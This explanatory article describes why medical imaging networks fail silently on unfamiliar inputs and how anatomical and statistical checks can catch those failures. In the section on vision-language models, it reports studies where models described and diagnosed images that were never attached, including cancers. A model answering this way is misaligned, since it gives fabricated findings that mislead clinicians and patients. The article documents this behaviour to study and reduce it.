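# Why neural networks fail silently on unfamiliar medical images, and how checks against anatomical knowledge can catch the failures

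## What silent failure means in medical imaging

In medical image analysis, a silent failure is a wrong output that a computer program gives its user without warning. These programs are mostly neural networks, large mathematical functions whose adjustable numbers (parameters) are learned from worked examples. Older programs instead followed rules written by a programmer. Hospitals use neural networks to find disease in X-rays, measure organs and outline tumours, partly because the number of scans is growing faster than the number of people who can read them. *Robustness of Medical Image Segmentation Algorithms in the Context of Federated Data* (Zenk, 2025) cites figures showing that the number of computed tomography (CT) and magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) scans in England rose by 29.8% in five years, and an estimate that the United Kingdom had 30% fewer clinical radiologists than it needed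 in 2023.

A neural network gives an answer for any image in the right format. The answer is usually good when the image resembles the training examples, but it can be badly wrong when the image is unfamiliar, and the output may contain nothing to distinguish the bad answer from a good one.

### What the networks take in and return

A neural network receives an image as a grid of numbers. In an X-ray, each number gives the brightness of one pixel. A CT or MRI scan is a stack of slices made up of small boxes called voxels.

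A classifier turns this grid into a probability for each category on a fixed list, such as "benign" and "malignant". Somebody then has to choose the threshold at which a probability becomes a decision. *G4 & the balanced metric family*, an article on testing medical devices, describes 50% as a common choice. At that threshold, a chest X-ray with a 62% probability of pneumonia counts as positive and one with a 41% probability counts as negative.

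A regression network outputs a number on a continuous scale, such as the age of a child's skeleton in months, estimated from a hand X-ray. It usually outputs only that number, without a probability.

A segmentation network assigns every pixel or voxel in a scan to a structure. If the structures are "kidney" and "background", the result is a mask, a grid the same size as the scan in which each voxel has one of the two labels. Doctors usually use the mask to compute the volume of a tumour or to mark the organs that a radiotherapy beam should spare. An error in the mask therefore becomes an error in the volume or the treatment plan, and the person who reads the volume may never see the mask.

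Training is much the same for all of them. Developers collect images that experts have already labelled with the right answer, such as a diagnosis, a measurement or a hand-drawn mask. The network computes its own answer for each image, a loss function measures the gap between the two answers as a single number, and an optimisation algorithm adjusts the parameters slightly to narrow the gap. After many repetitions, the developers stop training and keep the parameters as they are.

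This procedure also fixes the set of possible answers. A classifier for benign and malignant moles has two outputs, and a standard last step, the softmax function, scales them to add up to one. The network assigns these two probabilities even to a photograph of a chair or a skin disease absent from the training images, because it has no output for "neither". The kidney network has to label every voxel "kidney" or "background" even in a scan of the head, and the bone-age network returns some number of months for an X-ray of a foot. *Teaching AI for Radiology Applications*, a syllabus from four professional societies, therefore tells users to expect responses that are representative of the training data and failures that are distinctly non-human.

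### Distribution shift

At best, what a network learns holds only for images from the same source as its training images. Any difference between the training images and the images the network is later used on is called a distribution shift, and papers call an image outside the range of the training images "out-of-distribution".

Zenk, who follows earlier work by Castro and colleagues, gives the idea an exact form. Let Z stand for the patient's real anatomy, X for the image that the scanner makes of it, and Y for the label that an expert attaches to the image. The probability of meeting a given combination is then a product of three factors:

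P(X, Y, Z) = P(Z) × P(X | Z) × P(Y | X)

Each factor can change while the others stay the same. P(Z) changes when the patients differ, for example because they are older (population shift). P(X | Z) changes when the same anatomy produces a different image, for example because the hospital bought a new scanner (acquisition shift). P(Y | X) changes when the experts at the new hospital outline or name structures differently (annotation shift). In annotation shift, the patients and images may be unchanged, and the network's output is wrong only by the new hospital's conventions. *Causal Attribution of Model Performance Gaps in Medical Imaging Under Distribution Shifts* (2025) describes a network for lesions in the brain's white matter that performs poorly at a new hospital. Any of the three shifts could be the cause, and the drop in performance alone is not enough to tell which.

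*Understanding Silent Failures in Medical Image Classification* (Bungert, Kobelke and Jaeger, 2023) uses slightly different categories. It keeps acquisition shift and adds image corruption, such as blur or noise, and "manifestation shift", where a disease appears in a variant that the training images did not contain.

It is hard to predict how much accuracy a network will lose at a new site. In *Foundation Model and Radiomics Distance Scores for Post-Hoc Segmentation Failure Detection*, Joham, Guglielmo and colleagues (2026) trained five networks to outline the prostate on MRI scans from one site and combined their masks by majority vote. They measured agreement with an expert's mask using the Dice score (formula below), where 100 is perfect agreement. The combined masks averaged 92.8 at the training site and 89.0, 86.0, 68.2, 63.1 and 18.0 at five other sites. The training site had picked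 up the signal with a coil on the body surface, while three of the others used a coil inside the rectum, which distorts the shape of the prostate. Those three sites scored 89.0, 63.1 and 18.0, which were both the best and the worst results among the new sites. The groups were small, between 12 and 30 patients, but knowing which coil each site used would clearly not have been enough to predict where the networks would fail.

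### The error, the missed error and the action

*SimpleMind adds thinking to deep neural networks* (Choi, Wahi-Anwar and Brown, 2022) describes SimpleMind, software that compares the output of neural networks with written facts about anatomy. In one example, a network outlines the kidneys on a CT scan, but its mask also includes a region connected to neither kidney. A medical student would reject the extra region at a glance, but the network has no way to do so because it was trained only to label voxels.

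Suppose a second program computes kidney volume from this mask and prints it in a report. The stray region adds a few millilitres, but the failure is silent because the total still looks reasonable and nobody opens the image. If a program instead measures where each region lies relative to the spine and discards the stray one, as SimpleMind did, the failure is no longer silent, even though the network made the same error.

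The network's error, the failure of any check to detect it, and a person's decision to act on the result have different causes and remedies, so it is useful to distinguish them.

Better training data can make errors rarer but cannot eliminate them, and whether anyone notices the remaining errors depends on whether a check flags them. Bungert and colleagues define silent failures as cases that the classifier gets wrong and its confidence score fails to flag. This score is computed for each case and should be low when the output is likely to be wrong. The definition also extends to other checks, including tests against anatomy. According to Joham and colleagues, however, segmentation models in use rarely come with quality control.

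A network can assign high probabilities to a poor outline. *Lifelong Learning in the Clinical Open World* (González, 2023) shows one heart scan outlined by three networks. The network trained on images from the same make of scanner reached a Dice score of 0.96 (on a scale from 0 to 1), while the two trained on other images reached 0.73 and 0.86. The maximum softmax value was 0.99 for all three. As Zenk remarks, a person will often notice that a scan looks odd and admit to being unsure, but a network does not do this by itself.

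Accurate probabilities would not be enough either. A classifier could give 1,000 answers, each with a stated probability of 90%, and be right in 900 of them. It would be well calibrated, meaning that its stated probabilities match the observed frequencies, but no threshold could separate the 100 wrong answers from the 900 right ones because all 1,000 have the same score. Bungert and colleagues make the general point that calibration and the prevention of silent failures are separate matters.

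The third event depends on people, and here the evidence is discouraging. *Responsible Use of Artificial Intelligence Tools in Imaging Reporting*, a review for sonographers, describes a randomised experiment in which a computer system deliberately gave some readers of mammograms a wrong suggestion. With correct suggestions the readers were right about 80% of the time. With wrong ones, accuracy fell to 19.8% among inexperienced readers, 24.8% among the moderately experienced and 45.5% among the very experienced. In a chest X-ray experiment, clinicians followed incorrect advice even after the experimenters had told them that the system was unreliable. A general disclaimer, then, is a poor replacement for a warning about the particular case. (Nobody has yet run a comparable experiment on ultrasound during live scanning, so for that field these results are an extrapolation.)

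### Measuring a mask

Errors have to be defined before they can be counted. This is easy enough for a diagnosis, and a measurement can be counted as wrong if it differs from the true value by more than a set tolerance. Errors in masks are harder to define, because nearly every mask is wrong somewhere along its edge.

The most common measure is the Dice coefficient. If A is the expert's mask and B the network's, then

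Dice = 2 |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

where the bars count voxels and A ∩ B contains the voxels that both masks include. The value runs from 0 (no overlap) to 1 (identical masks), and some papers multiply it by 100. Take a kidney of 20,000 voxels, each a cube with sides of 2 mm, which makes 160 ml. The network marks all of it correctly and adds a stray region of 400 voxels near the pelvis. Dice is 40,000 / 40,400, or 0.99. By this measure the mask is nearly perfect.

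The Hausdorff distance gives a very different verdict. For each point of one mask's boundary, one finds the distance to the nearest point of the other's. One does this in both directions and keeps the largest distance of all:

HD(A, B) = max { max d(a, B), max d(b, A) }

Here d(a, B) is the distance from a point a of A to the nearest point of B. If the far end of the stray region is 120 mm from the kidney, the Hausdorff distance is 120 mm. If the same 400 voxels instead formed a thin patch on the kidney's surface, Dice would still be 0.99, but the Hausdorff distance would be 2 mm. Taha and Hanbury (2015) explain in *Metrics for evaluating 3D medical image segmentation* that overlap measures count false voxels regardless of where they are, whereas the Hausdorff distance is highly sensitive to small regions far from the target.

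This sensitivity also means that a single pixel the expert marked by mistake can spoil the score, as Reinke, Tizabi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Understanding metric-related pitfalls in image analysis validation*. Many papers therefore report the 95th percentile of the distances instead of the maximum. That is a doubtful choice for studying silent failures, because a stray region that supplies fewer than 5% of the boundary points can drop out of the result altogether.

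The reported distance also depends on the software used to compute it. *Understanding implementation pitfalls of distance-based metrics for image segmentation* (Podobnik and Vrtovec, 2024) compared 11 open-source tools on the same pairs of masks and found Hausdorff distances that differed by more than 100 mm. One tool ignored the physical size of the voxels; in the kidney example it would report 60 where the true distance is 120 mm. The tools also differed in how they computed the 95th percentile and in what they returned when a mask was empty, as happens when a network misses an organ completely. Distances from two papers are comparable only if both used the same implementation.

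A high Dice score can also hide missed objects when an image contains several. Suppose a liver contains one tumour of 900 voxels and two of 50 each. A network that outlines the large one perfectly and misses both small ones still scores 1,800 / 1,900, or about 0.95. For this reason, Reinke and colleagues warn against using voxel overlap to judge how well a network detects separate objects.

All these measures require an expert's mask for comparison. One is available during testing, but in daily use the network is needed because no such mask exists, so a check has to judge the output without one.

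### Measuring a check

A check sorts outputs into those it flags and those it lets through, so the vocabulary of diagnostic tests applies to it, with "wrong output" in the place of "disease". Sensitivity is the share of wrong outputs that the check flags. Specificity is the share of correct outputs that it lets through, and the rest of the correct ones are false alarms. The positive predictive value is the share of flagged outputs that really are wrong. The negative predictive value is the share of unflagged outputs that really are correct, and whatever it lacks of 100% is silent failure. (In papers on diagnosis "positive" usually means that the patient has the disease, and it is worth finding out which sense an author intends.)

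Suppose two hospitals each process 1,000 scans and use a check with a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of 90%. The network is wrong in 50 cases at the first hospital and in 200 at the second, where the scans are less familiar.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs | 50 | 200 |
| Wrong and flagged | 40 | 160 |
| Wrong and not flagged (silent failures) | 10 | 40 |
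| Correct but flagged (false alarms) | 95 | 80 |
| Positive predictive value | 40 / 135 = 30% | 160 / 240 = 67% |
| Negative predictive value | 855 / 865 = 98.8% | 720 / 760 = 94.7% |

At the first hospital seven warnings in ten are false, and staff may well learn to click them away. At the second the warnings are worth more and silence is worth less. The general relation, which *Interpreting PPV and NPV of Diagnostic Tests with Uncertain Prevalence* derives from Bayes' law, is

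PPV = (sensitivity × prevalence) / (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

with prevalence here meaning the share of outputs that are wrong. *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research* states the usual assumption that sensitivity and specificity are stable properties of a test while predictive values move with prevalence. For checks on neural networks even the first half of this is unsafe. Bungert and colleagues found a confidence score that beat all its rivals when one clinic supplied the unfamiliar skin images and fell behind when another did.

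Many checks produce a score, and the user sets the threshold above which an output counts as suspect. A lower threshold catches more errors but raises more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and the area under it, the AUROC, summarizes the curve in one number. *Methods of determining optimal cut-point of diagnostic biomarkers* interprets the AUROC as the probability that a randomly chosen diseased person scores higher than a randomly chosen healthy one. For a check, it is the probability that a randomly chosen wrong output gets a higher suspicion score than a randomly chosen correct one. If two wrong outputs have scores of 0.9 and 0.4, and three correct ones have 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the wrong output scores higher in five of the six possible pairs, so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. An uninformative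 score would have an AUROC of 0.5.

The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, not on any particular threshold. At a threshold of 0.5, the check in this example catches one of the two errors and flags one of the three correct outputs, a much weaker result than an AUROC of 0.83 suggests. A hospital has to choose one threshold to use, so it needs to know the sensitivity and the number of false alarms at that threshold.

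### The order of the work

Protection against silent failure starts with a list of the unfamiliar inputs a system is likely to receive and the harm each could do. Statistical scores can then detect some of the unfamiliar images and doubtful outputs as they arrive. Tests against explicit anatomical knowledge come next, because an output can break the rules of anatomy even when its scores look normal, as the stray piece of kidney does. When an output fails, either a second method replaces it or the system abstains and hands the case to a person. The last step is to test the safeguards on known errors, and to keep testing them after the scanners and patients change.

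## Why a network answers every input, often with confidence

In *Can AI distinguish a bone radiograph from photos of flowers or cars?*, Yi, Arun and colleagues (2021) uploaded photographs of flowers and cars to a program that estimates bone age, and it returned a bone age for every photograph.

The network behind the program was trained on 12,612 X-rays of children's left hands from two American hospitals. It won a 2017 competition run by the Radiological Society of North America, with bone-age estimates that differed from the radiologists' by 4.3 months on average. Anyone could use it through a free website. The researchers uploaded 50 hand X-rays and 350 unsuitable images: 50 X-rays of children's elbows, 50 X-rays of adult chests, and 50 pictures each of street numbers, faces, flowers, cars and houses. The program returned a bone age for all 400 images, without any warning, in an average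 of 1.1 seconds per image.

The network had not learned enough about growing bones in general to give a useful answer for an elbow. The elbow X-rays came from children with an average age of 10.3 years, but the estimates averaged 5.2. For 50 chest X-rays of children aged one to five, the estimates averaged 11.2 years, and 49 were above five. The researchers compared the estimates with the children's actual ages because they had no hand X-rays of the same patients, but that can hardly explain gaps this large. The elbow results are more worrying than the flower results because mislabelling an X-ray is an ordinary mistake and 5.2 years is a believable bone age.

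Yi and colleagues tested only one program and noted that its paid version might contain a check. *Accuracy and self-validation of automated bone age determination* describes a different program, BoneXpert, designed to reject images outside its limits. A network can therefore reject images, but only if its developers build in a way to do so.

### From pixels to an answer

The website first resized each upload to 500 by 500 pixels, so pictures of a flower and a hand both became grids of numbers of the same size. A network passes such a grid through a series of layers, which multiply the numbers by learned parameters, add up the products and apply a simple function to the results. The early layers produce features, which are numbers that measure patterns such as edges, and later layers combine these into features for more complex patterns. A picture of the wrong thing can't make this arithmetic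 fail, and the arithmetic takes equally long for any picture.

In a classifier, the last layer turns the features into one score per class, and the softmax function turns the scores z into probabilities p:

p_k = exp(z_k) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + … + exp(z_K))

Here K is the number of classes. With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The formula leaves no share for "none of these", and it depends only on the differences between the scores. Scores of −98, −99 and −100 might mean that the image matches none of the classes, but they give the same probabilities.

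Multiplying the scores 2, 1 and 0 by five raises the probability of the first class from 0.67 to 0.993. The classifier now looks almost certain, although the order of the classes is the same and the evidence for them may be too. Training encourages these larger scores. The usual loss for one image is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the right class, which is 0.41 for a probability of 0.67 and 0.007 for 0.993. A network that already ranks the right class first can therefore keep lowering its loss by making its scores larger.

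Some chest X-ray classifiers give each finding its own yes-or-no probability, rather than probabilities that must add up to 1, so all of them can be low at once. But ordinary training doesn't teach these classifiers to give low probabilities for unsuitable images. In *Vision-language models for chest radiography do not always need the image*, Lotfinia, Ziegelmayer and colleagues (2026) tested a system of this kind, which applies one simple classifier per finding to the features of a network named RAD-DINO. They asked it 1,852 questions about whether a finding was present, and replaced every X-ray with the same photograph of a cat. The system answered yes to 84.0% of the questions, and to 76.6% when the image was random noise.

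A regression network like the one for bone age has no softmax. Its last layer outputs a weighted sum of features, and almost any sum can be read as a number of months.

A segmentation network applies the softmax at every voxel, so a scan of 100 slices with 512 by 512 voxels each requires about 26 million choices between "kidney" and "background". Neighbouring voxels share many features, so the masks are usually smooth, but no step in the calculation requires a kidney to be in one piece or the patient to have one. In *Beyond Masks*, Gupta, Yuille and Zhou (2026) show a public CT scan whose reference annotation contains no left kidney. A fast version of TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines organs, still marked 19,336 voxels as left kidney. Gupta and colleagues argue that a segmentation model has "no native way to declare an entity absent". This is slightly too strong, since a network can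 return an empty mask by labelling every voxel as background. But to do so it must get millions of separate choices right, and a patch of fat that resembles kidney is enough to make some of them wrong.

### Confidence far from the training data

The softmax example does not explain why an unfamiliar image would produce large scores. Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) answered this with a mathematical proof for one kind of input in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their proof applies to networks that use the rectified linear unit (ReLU), a very common function that keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero.

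Consider all the images for which the same units in the network give positive numbers. For these images every ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, so the whole network reduces to a linear formula:

f(x) = Vx + a

Here x is the image as a list of pixel values, f(x) is the list of scores, V is a matrix with one row per class, and a is a list of constants. The space of all possible inputs is divided into a finite number of such regions, each with flat sides and its own V and a.

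Now multiply every pixel of x by a number α and let α grow. The scaled image moves along a straight line and passes from region to region. The regions are convex, so the line cannot return to one it has left, and since there are finitely many, it must eventually stay in the same region for good. In that last region the score of class k is

f_k(αx) = α (v_k · x) + a_k

where v_k is the row of V for that class. The constants soon stop mattering, and the gaps between the scores grow in proportion to α. This is the same multiplication that turned 0.67 into 0.993, now without a limit, so the probability of the leading class approaches 1.

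The proof assumes that no two classes have identical rows of V in the last region, a condition Hein and colleagues consider very weak, and that x is not one of the rare inputs for which two classes tie. Dividing all scores by a constant does not help, because a larger α makes up for it. Rejecting answers with low confidence does not help either, because the confidence is close to 1. Other designs avoid this problem. In a radial basis function network, for example, the scores depend on the distance to stored training examples, and the probabilities become nearly equal far away from all of them.

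Researchers scaled the pixel values in images of random noise until a network was 99.9% confident in its answer. The median scaling factor was 1.5 for a network that reads handwritten digits and 8.1 for one trained on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs of ten kinds of object. Scaling usually pushed some pixel values outside the permitted range. Even after the researchers forced these values back into range, the digit network was more than 95% confident on 98.7% of the images, and the CIFAR-10 network on 99.9%.

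The theorem is a poor explanation for overconfidence on realistic medical scans, though it is often cited as the reason. Pixel values have a maximum, so α cannot grow without limit, and an MRI scan from a new machine lies close to the training images, in a region the theorem does not cover. Overconfidence there is less extreme. The CIFAR-10 network had an average confidence of 0.949 on new photographs of its ten kinds of object and 0.764 on photographs of other kinds, from CIFAR-100. But the two groups overlapped so much that a confidence threshold that accepted 95% of the familiar photographs also accepted 71.5% of the unfamiliar ones.

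### Shortcuts and lost distinctions

High confidence on ordinary unfamiliar scans has more to do with the features a network learns. Training favours any feature that helps predict the training labels, whether or not it relates to the disease. Researchers call a feature that predicts the labels for the wrong reason a shortcut. Lotfinia and colleagues list earlier studies in which medical image classifiers relied on scanner artefacts, features correlated with race, and traces of the imaging process that happened to coincide with a higher rate of disease.

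Suppose a hospital uses its portable X-ray machine mainly for very ill patients, and the machine leaves a faint pattern in the image. A classifier can learn to predict pneumonia from that pattern. If a second hospital uses the same kind of machine for all its patients, the pattern is as strong as before, and the classifier predicts pneumonia with its usual confidence. A softmax probability reflects how strongly the learned features favour a class, but not whether those features are still good evidence for it.

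A network can also lack the features needed to distinguish an unfamiliar image from a familiar one. It reduces hundreds of thousands of pixel values to far fewer features, and each ReLU turns every negative number into zero, so two quite different images can end up with the same features. The network then gives both images the same output with the same confidence, and any other score computed from those features is also the same for both.

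Something similar happened with the skin-lesion classifier of Bungert and colleagues. At a clinic whose images were left out of training, some malignant lesions were smaller, brighter and rounder than those in the training data. Their features lay deep among those of benign lesions, and the classifier confidently called them benign. (The plot showing this reduces the features to three dimensions, which can distort distances, but the confident errors don't depend on the plot.) Brightening an image could have a similar effect, because it made the skin around a malignant lesion look smoother.

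### What calibration leaves out

The standard way to correct probabilities that are too high is temperature scaling, which divides all scores by a constant T before the softmax. Developers choose T so that the network is well calibrated on a set of familiar images. With T = 5, the scores 10, 5 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0, and the highest probability falls from 0.993 to 0.67.

However, T is the same for every image. In a classifier with two classes, the higher probability depends only on the gap between the two scores divided by T, so the images keep the same order from least to most confident. A wrong answer that ranked above most correct ones before the correction still ranks above them afterwards. With more classes, the order can change somewhat. The calibration also holds only for images like those used to choose T. A network may be right 90% of the time at its own hospital and 60% of the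 time at another, yet assign about 90% confidence to its answers at both.

González, Gotkowski and colleagues (2022), in *Distance-based detection of out-of-distribution silent failures for Covid-19 lung lesion segmentation*, trained a network to outline lung lesions using 160 chest CT scans of Covid-19 patients. They compared seven confidence scores, including the temperature-scaled softmax. For each score, they measured the calibration error, here the average gap between the confidence and the Dice score of the mask. They also set a threshold that accepted 95% of the training scans and measured the share of scans from two unfamiliar collections that passed as familiar. Temperature scaling had the lowest calibration error, 0.02, but accepted 89% of the unfamiliar scans. It gave most scans nearly the same middling score, which was close to their average Dice but useless for telling good masks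 from bad ones. When the researchers gave the network scans from collections for the spleen and the colon, the same score accepted 93% of the scans from the spleen collection and 81% from the colon collection.

### Requests for an organ that is not there

A newer kind of segmentation model outlines what the user names in a text prompt, such as "left kidney" or "liver tumour". In one common design, a language model processes the image and the prompt, then outputs a special marker that triggers a second network to draw the mask. Most training prompts name something that is in the image, so the model has few chances to learn when to omit the marker. *MedVeriSeg* (Tong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that such models almost always draw a mask, whether or not the target is in the image. *R²Seg* (2025) reports the same problem when text-prompted models are given scans without tumours.

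Tong and colleagues built a test of whether a check can catch requests for something the image does not show. It has 3,008 such requests, which three clinicians reviewed, and 3,014 requests for something the image does show. Their own check measures how the model's internal response to the request spreads over the image. The response tends to concentrate in one place when the target is present and to scatter when it is absent. These measurements alone were too unreliable (57 right out of 101 in a small trial), so in unclear cases a general vision-language model also examines the image and a map of the response.

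The combined check was right for 83.9% of the requests, compared with 88.2% for medical students and 65.5% for the same vision-language model when asked only whether the target was there. It accepted about 90% of the valid requests. The published precision and recall imply that it also accepted about 22% of the requests for an absent organ or lesion, and these would still lead to a mask.

Only some designs have this weakness. Gupta and colleagues criticise masks because they cannot express absence, but they also found several systems that handle it, including BiomedParse, which covers 82 types of object and can report that one is missing.

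### Questions about an image that is not there

A closed set of answers does not fully explain silent failure, because vision-language models can also fail silently. These models have no fixed list of diagnoses. They answer questions about images in ordinary sentences, so they could write that they have received no image.

Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage*, sent leading models 200 questions, such as what type of fracture a chest X-ray showed, without attaching any image. The models, which included GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, described details of the missing image more than 60% of the time on average. With extra instructions of a kind developers often use in evaluations, the rate rose to 90–100% for most of them. Models released since then may do the same, because some newer versions in this test did worse than their predecessors.

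Gemini 3 Pro was asked 200 times about each of five kinds of medical image, with no image attached. It invented diseases more often than it reported a normal result or gave no diagnosis, and its common answers included heart attacks and melanoma. If a photograph of a mole fails to upload, the model could therefore diagnose cancer.

Ahmed, Miah and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline*, trace this to the training loss. They compare the best possible model with the best model that ignores the image and answers from the question alone. The difference in their average loss is

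L(question only) − L(best) = I(A; V | Q)

The right-hand side is the conditional mutual information, which measures how much information the image V adds about the answer A once the question Q is known. Suppose that 95% of the training questions about fractures have the answer "yes". A model that ignores the X-ray and gives "yes" a probability of 0.95 has an average loss of about 0.20, so using the image can reduce its loss only a little. If half the answers were "yes", the best model that ignores the X-ray would have a loss of 0.69. Every training question also comes with the correct image, so the loss does not depend on what the model does when the image is missing or wrong.

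The problem is much worse in some models than in others. In the cat experiment of Lotfinia and colleagues, a general model, Gemma-4-26B, declined to answer 1,599 of the 1,852 questions about findings, mostly saying that there was no chest. It declined all of them when given no image, but only 840 when given noise. LLaVA-Med-7B, a model built for medicine, answered yes to every question it answered, whatever the image. *The Illusion of Readiness in Health AI* (2025) gives examples in which most models still made a diagnosis after the image was removed, and only GPT-4o consistently declined.

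Ordinary accuracy scores can hide this. One test had 452 questions about findings that were present in every case, so answering yes each time would have scored 100%. A language model that received no images scored 91.8%, higher than the multimodal models that used the X-rays.

A model can give a diagnosis even when the relevant part of the image is hidden. *How Medical VLMs Underutilize Their Vision Encoders* (2026) covered up the skin lesion in 200 photographs and asked MedGemma-4B, another medical model, for a diagnosis. It gave one in 88% of cases, usually basal cell carcinoma. When the prompt asked it to describe the lesion first, it abstained in 72% of cases, a large improvement, but it still diagnosed more than a quarter of the covered lesions.

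Models make a related error on unusual anatomy, reporting the organs that people normally have. In *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney*, Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues (2025) tested 25 vision-language models on 100 images of rare anatomy and 100 matching images of typical anatomy. The models' average accuracy was 71% on the typical images and 28% on the rare ones. Three medical students averaged 83% on the rare images. For patients whose kidneys had fused into one, the models reported two separate kidneys in 96% of cases. Warning the models that the anatomy might be unusual raised accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points for most of those tested. Offering "Unsure" as an answer made little difference, because leading models chose it for only 2.5% of the rare images, slightly less often than for the typical ones.

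### Training on the unfamiliar

If networks fail on such inputs because training never covers them, developers could include them in training. They could add a "none of these" class of unsuitable images, or train the network to give every class the same probability when an image does not belong to any of them.

Hein and colleagues tried the latter. Half the images in each training step were noise, made from random or shuffled pixels and then blurred. The table shows the average confidence of the CIFAR-10 network, which has ten classes, so its confidence can't fall below 0.100.

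| Test images | Ordinary training | Training with noise |
|---|---|---|
| New photographs of the ten kinds of object | 0.949 | 0.946 |
| Noise | 0.825 | 0.100 |
| House numbers | 0.800 | 0.327 |
| Photographs of other objects (CIFAR-100) | 0.764 | 0.761 |

The method did not reduce the network's accuracy on its own kind of photograph. It eliminated the overconfidence on noise and reduced it a good deal on house numbers, which the training had not included. It barely helped on photographs of other objects, even in a stronger version that searched around each noise image for the variant with the highest confidence. These are tiny photographs, not scans, but the pattern is a bad sign for hospitals, because a scan from a new machine resembles the training images much more than noise does.

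A "none" class has the same limitation, since it learns only from the examples somebody puts into it. By the ReLU theorem, one class still gets a probability close to 1 far from the training data, and that class may not be "none". González and colleagues also note that outlier training has to be planned from the start, so it cannot help a hospital that already has a finished network.

The results are much better when the extra examples resemble the failure. For each training image, *VoxTell* (2025), a text-prompted segmentation model, learned from two requests for structures in the scan and one for an absent structure, where the right answer was an empty mask. *Multi-head automated segmentation by incorporating detection head* (2026) adds a second output to a network, which estimates whether the structure is in the slice and blocks the mask if it appears absent. The average Dice loss (1 minus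 the Dice score) fell from 0.732 to 0.013.

Ahmed and colleagues ran the most thorough test of vision-language models. They used each of 3,000 training questions four times: with its proper image, with a black image, with a wrong image from the same field (such as another chest X-ray) and with an image from a different field. The right response to the last three was to decline. They then tested 15 trained versions of 10 models on 1,000 new questions from ten fields, including chest X-rays, pathology and scanned documents. Before this training, the models answered between 45.0% and 88.2% of the questions with invalid images as though the image supported the answer. Afterwards, they did so for between 2.9% and 18.1%. General training in refusing, without the wrong images, did not have this effect.

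Black images no longer caused any false answers, and most of the remaining errors involved a wrong image from the same field. In a hospital, this would be one patient's chest X-ray filed under another's name, the mix-up that staff are least likely to notice. Even the human annotators who judged a sample of the answers disagreed on 46 of 140 cases with a wrong image from the same field, compared with 13 of 140 with a black image.

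The training also made the models refuse questions they should have answered. Four versions of one model, which differed only in the random numbers used during training, refused between 3.5% and 25.0% of the questions with a proper image. A developer who uses this method therefore has to measure how often the finished model wrongly refuses to answer.

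## Which unfamiliar inputs to expect and what harm they can do

A list of unfamiliar inputs can start with the rules developers used to choose their training images. *Dimensionality Reduction and Nearest Neighbors for Improving Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Woodland, Patel and colleagues, 2024) describes two networks that outline the liver on MRI scans. Their training data included only scans that showed the whole liver with a clear edge, from patients who had never had liver surgery. Hospitals also scan people after liver surgery, and some of their scans are blurred or cut off part of the liver. The test scans met the same rules as the training scans, so the test results don't show how the networks perform in these cases.

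One can find the remaining inputs by following an image from the patient to the report and asking at each step what could differ from the training data. The patient may be a child or have an implant. The radiographer, who operates the scanner, may choose a different view. The scanner may use a new method of reconstruction, the computation that turns its measurements into an image. Software may then flip the image or file it under the wrong name. For each input, the list should also include the person most likely to notice the problem.

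| Unfamiliar input | Typical wrong output | Who could notice, and how |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong body part or view | An ordinary-looking answer that makes no sense for the image | Anyone who opens the image, but nobody if the doctor gets only a number |
| Cropped field of view | A volume that is too small | The radiographer, by checking the first and last slices |
| New scanner or reconstruction | A small error in many patients | An analyst who compares results from before and after the change |
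| Altered contrast or rotation | A shifted measurement | The radiographer, unless the viewing software corrects the image on screen only |
| Artefacts and implants | A hole in a mask, or a false finding beside metal | A radiologist who sees the mask on top of the scan |
| Children | Normal anatomy reported as disease, or disease missed | Anyone who checks the age in the patient's record |
| Rare anatomy | The usual number of organs in the usual places | A radiologist who reads the whole scan |
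| Earlier surgery | A mask for an organ the patient no longer has | The patient, the surgeon or anyone who reads the record |
| Disease absent from training | No finding, or the name of a familiar disease | A specialist, perhaps only after treatment has failed |

Unfamiliar inputs don't always do much harm. *Assessing the generalizability of artificial intelligence in radiology*, a 2025 systematic review, lists several networks that lost little accuracy at new sites. One that distinguished Covid-19 from influenza on chest CT had an AUROC of 0.91 on its developers' data and 0.90 elsewhere. Its specificity rose from 87.2% to 91.2%, but its sensitivity fell from 87.9% to 83.4%, so it missed a larger share of cases despite the similar AUROC.

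### Stress tests of a bone-age network

The network that gave bone ages for flowers and cars also performed well on a collection of hand X-rays that was new to it. *16Bit Deep Learning Bone Age Model (RSNA Pediatric Bone Age Challenge winner)* (Santomartino, Putman and colleagues, 2024) summarises a study that tested the network on 1,425 images from the competition it was built for and 1,202 from the new collection, the Digital Hand Atlas. The errors on the two collections did not differ significantly. The study then altered the X-rays to see what would make the network fail.

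The researchers rotated and flipped the images, changed their brightness and contrast, swapped black and white, lowered the resolution and added a letter like those marking the left or right hand. According to *Stress testing deep learning models*, a trade-press summary, 15 of the 21 alterations significantly changed the average error, and errors were consistently larger on the altered images.

*New study questions reliability of bone age AI* (2022), a conference report on the radiology news site AuntMinnie, says that turning the X-rays upside down raised the average error from 6.9 to 45.2 months and lowered the average estimate from 135.2 to 97.8 months, or from just over 11 years to just over 8. There were also 30% more clinically significant errors, which are those that would change the diagnosis. The researchers called a child's development delayed or advanced if the bone age was more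 than two standard deviations from the child's real age, so an error was clinically significant if it moved a child across one of these limits.

Doctors use bone age to diagnose growth disorders, follow puberty and decide on growth hormone treatment, as *Automated bone age assessment in rare pediatric growth disorders* explains. An estimate three years too low could send a healthy child for hormone tests. In a child whose skeleton is maturing too fast, the same error could hide the disorder by making the bone age look normal.

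At the conference, a representative of 16Bit, the company behind the network, asked how often such images occur in practice. The presenter, Samantha Santomartino, conceded that some of the alterations were extreme, but said that rotated or oversaturated images were not uncommon and that milder alterations also increased the errors. The milder alterations are probably more dangerous, because a small change in contrast is harder to notice than an upside-down hand.

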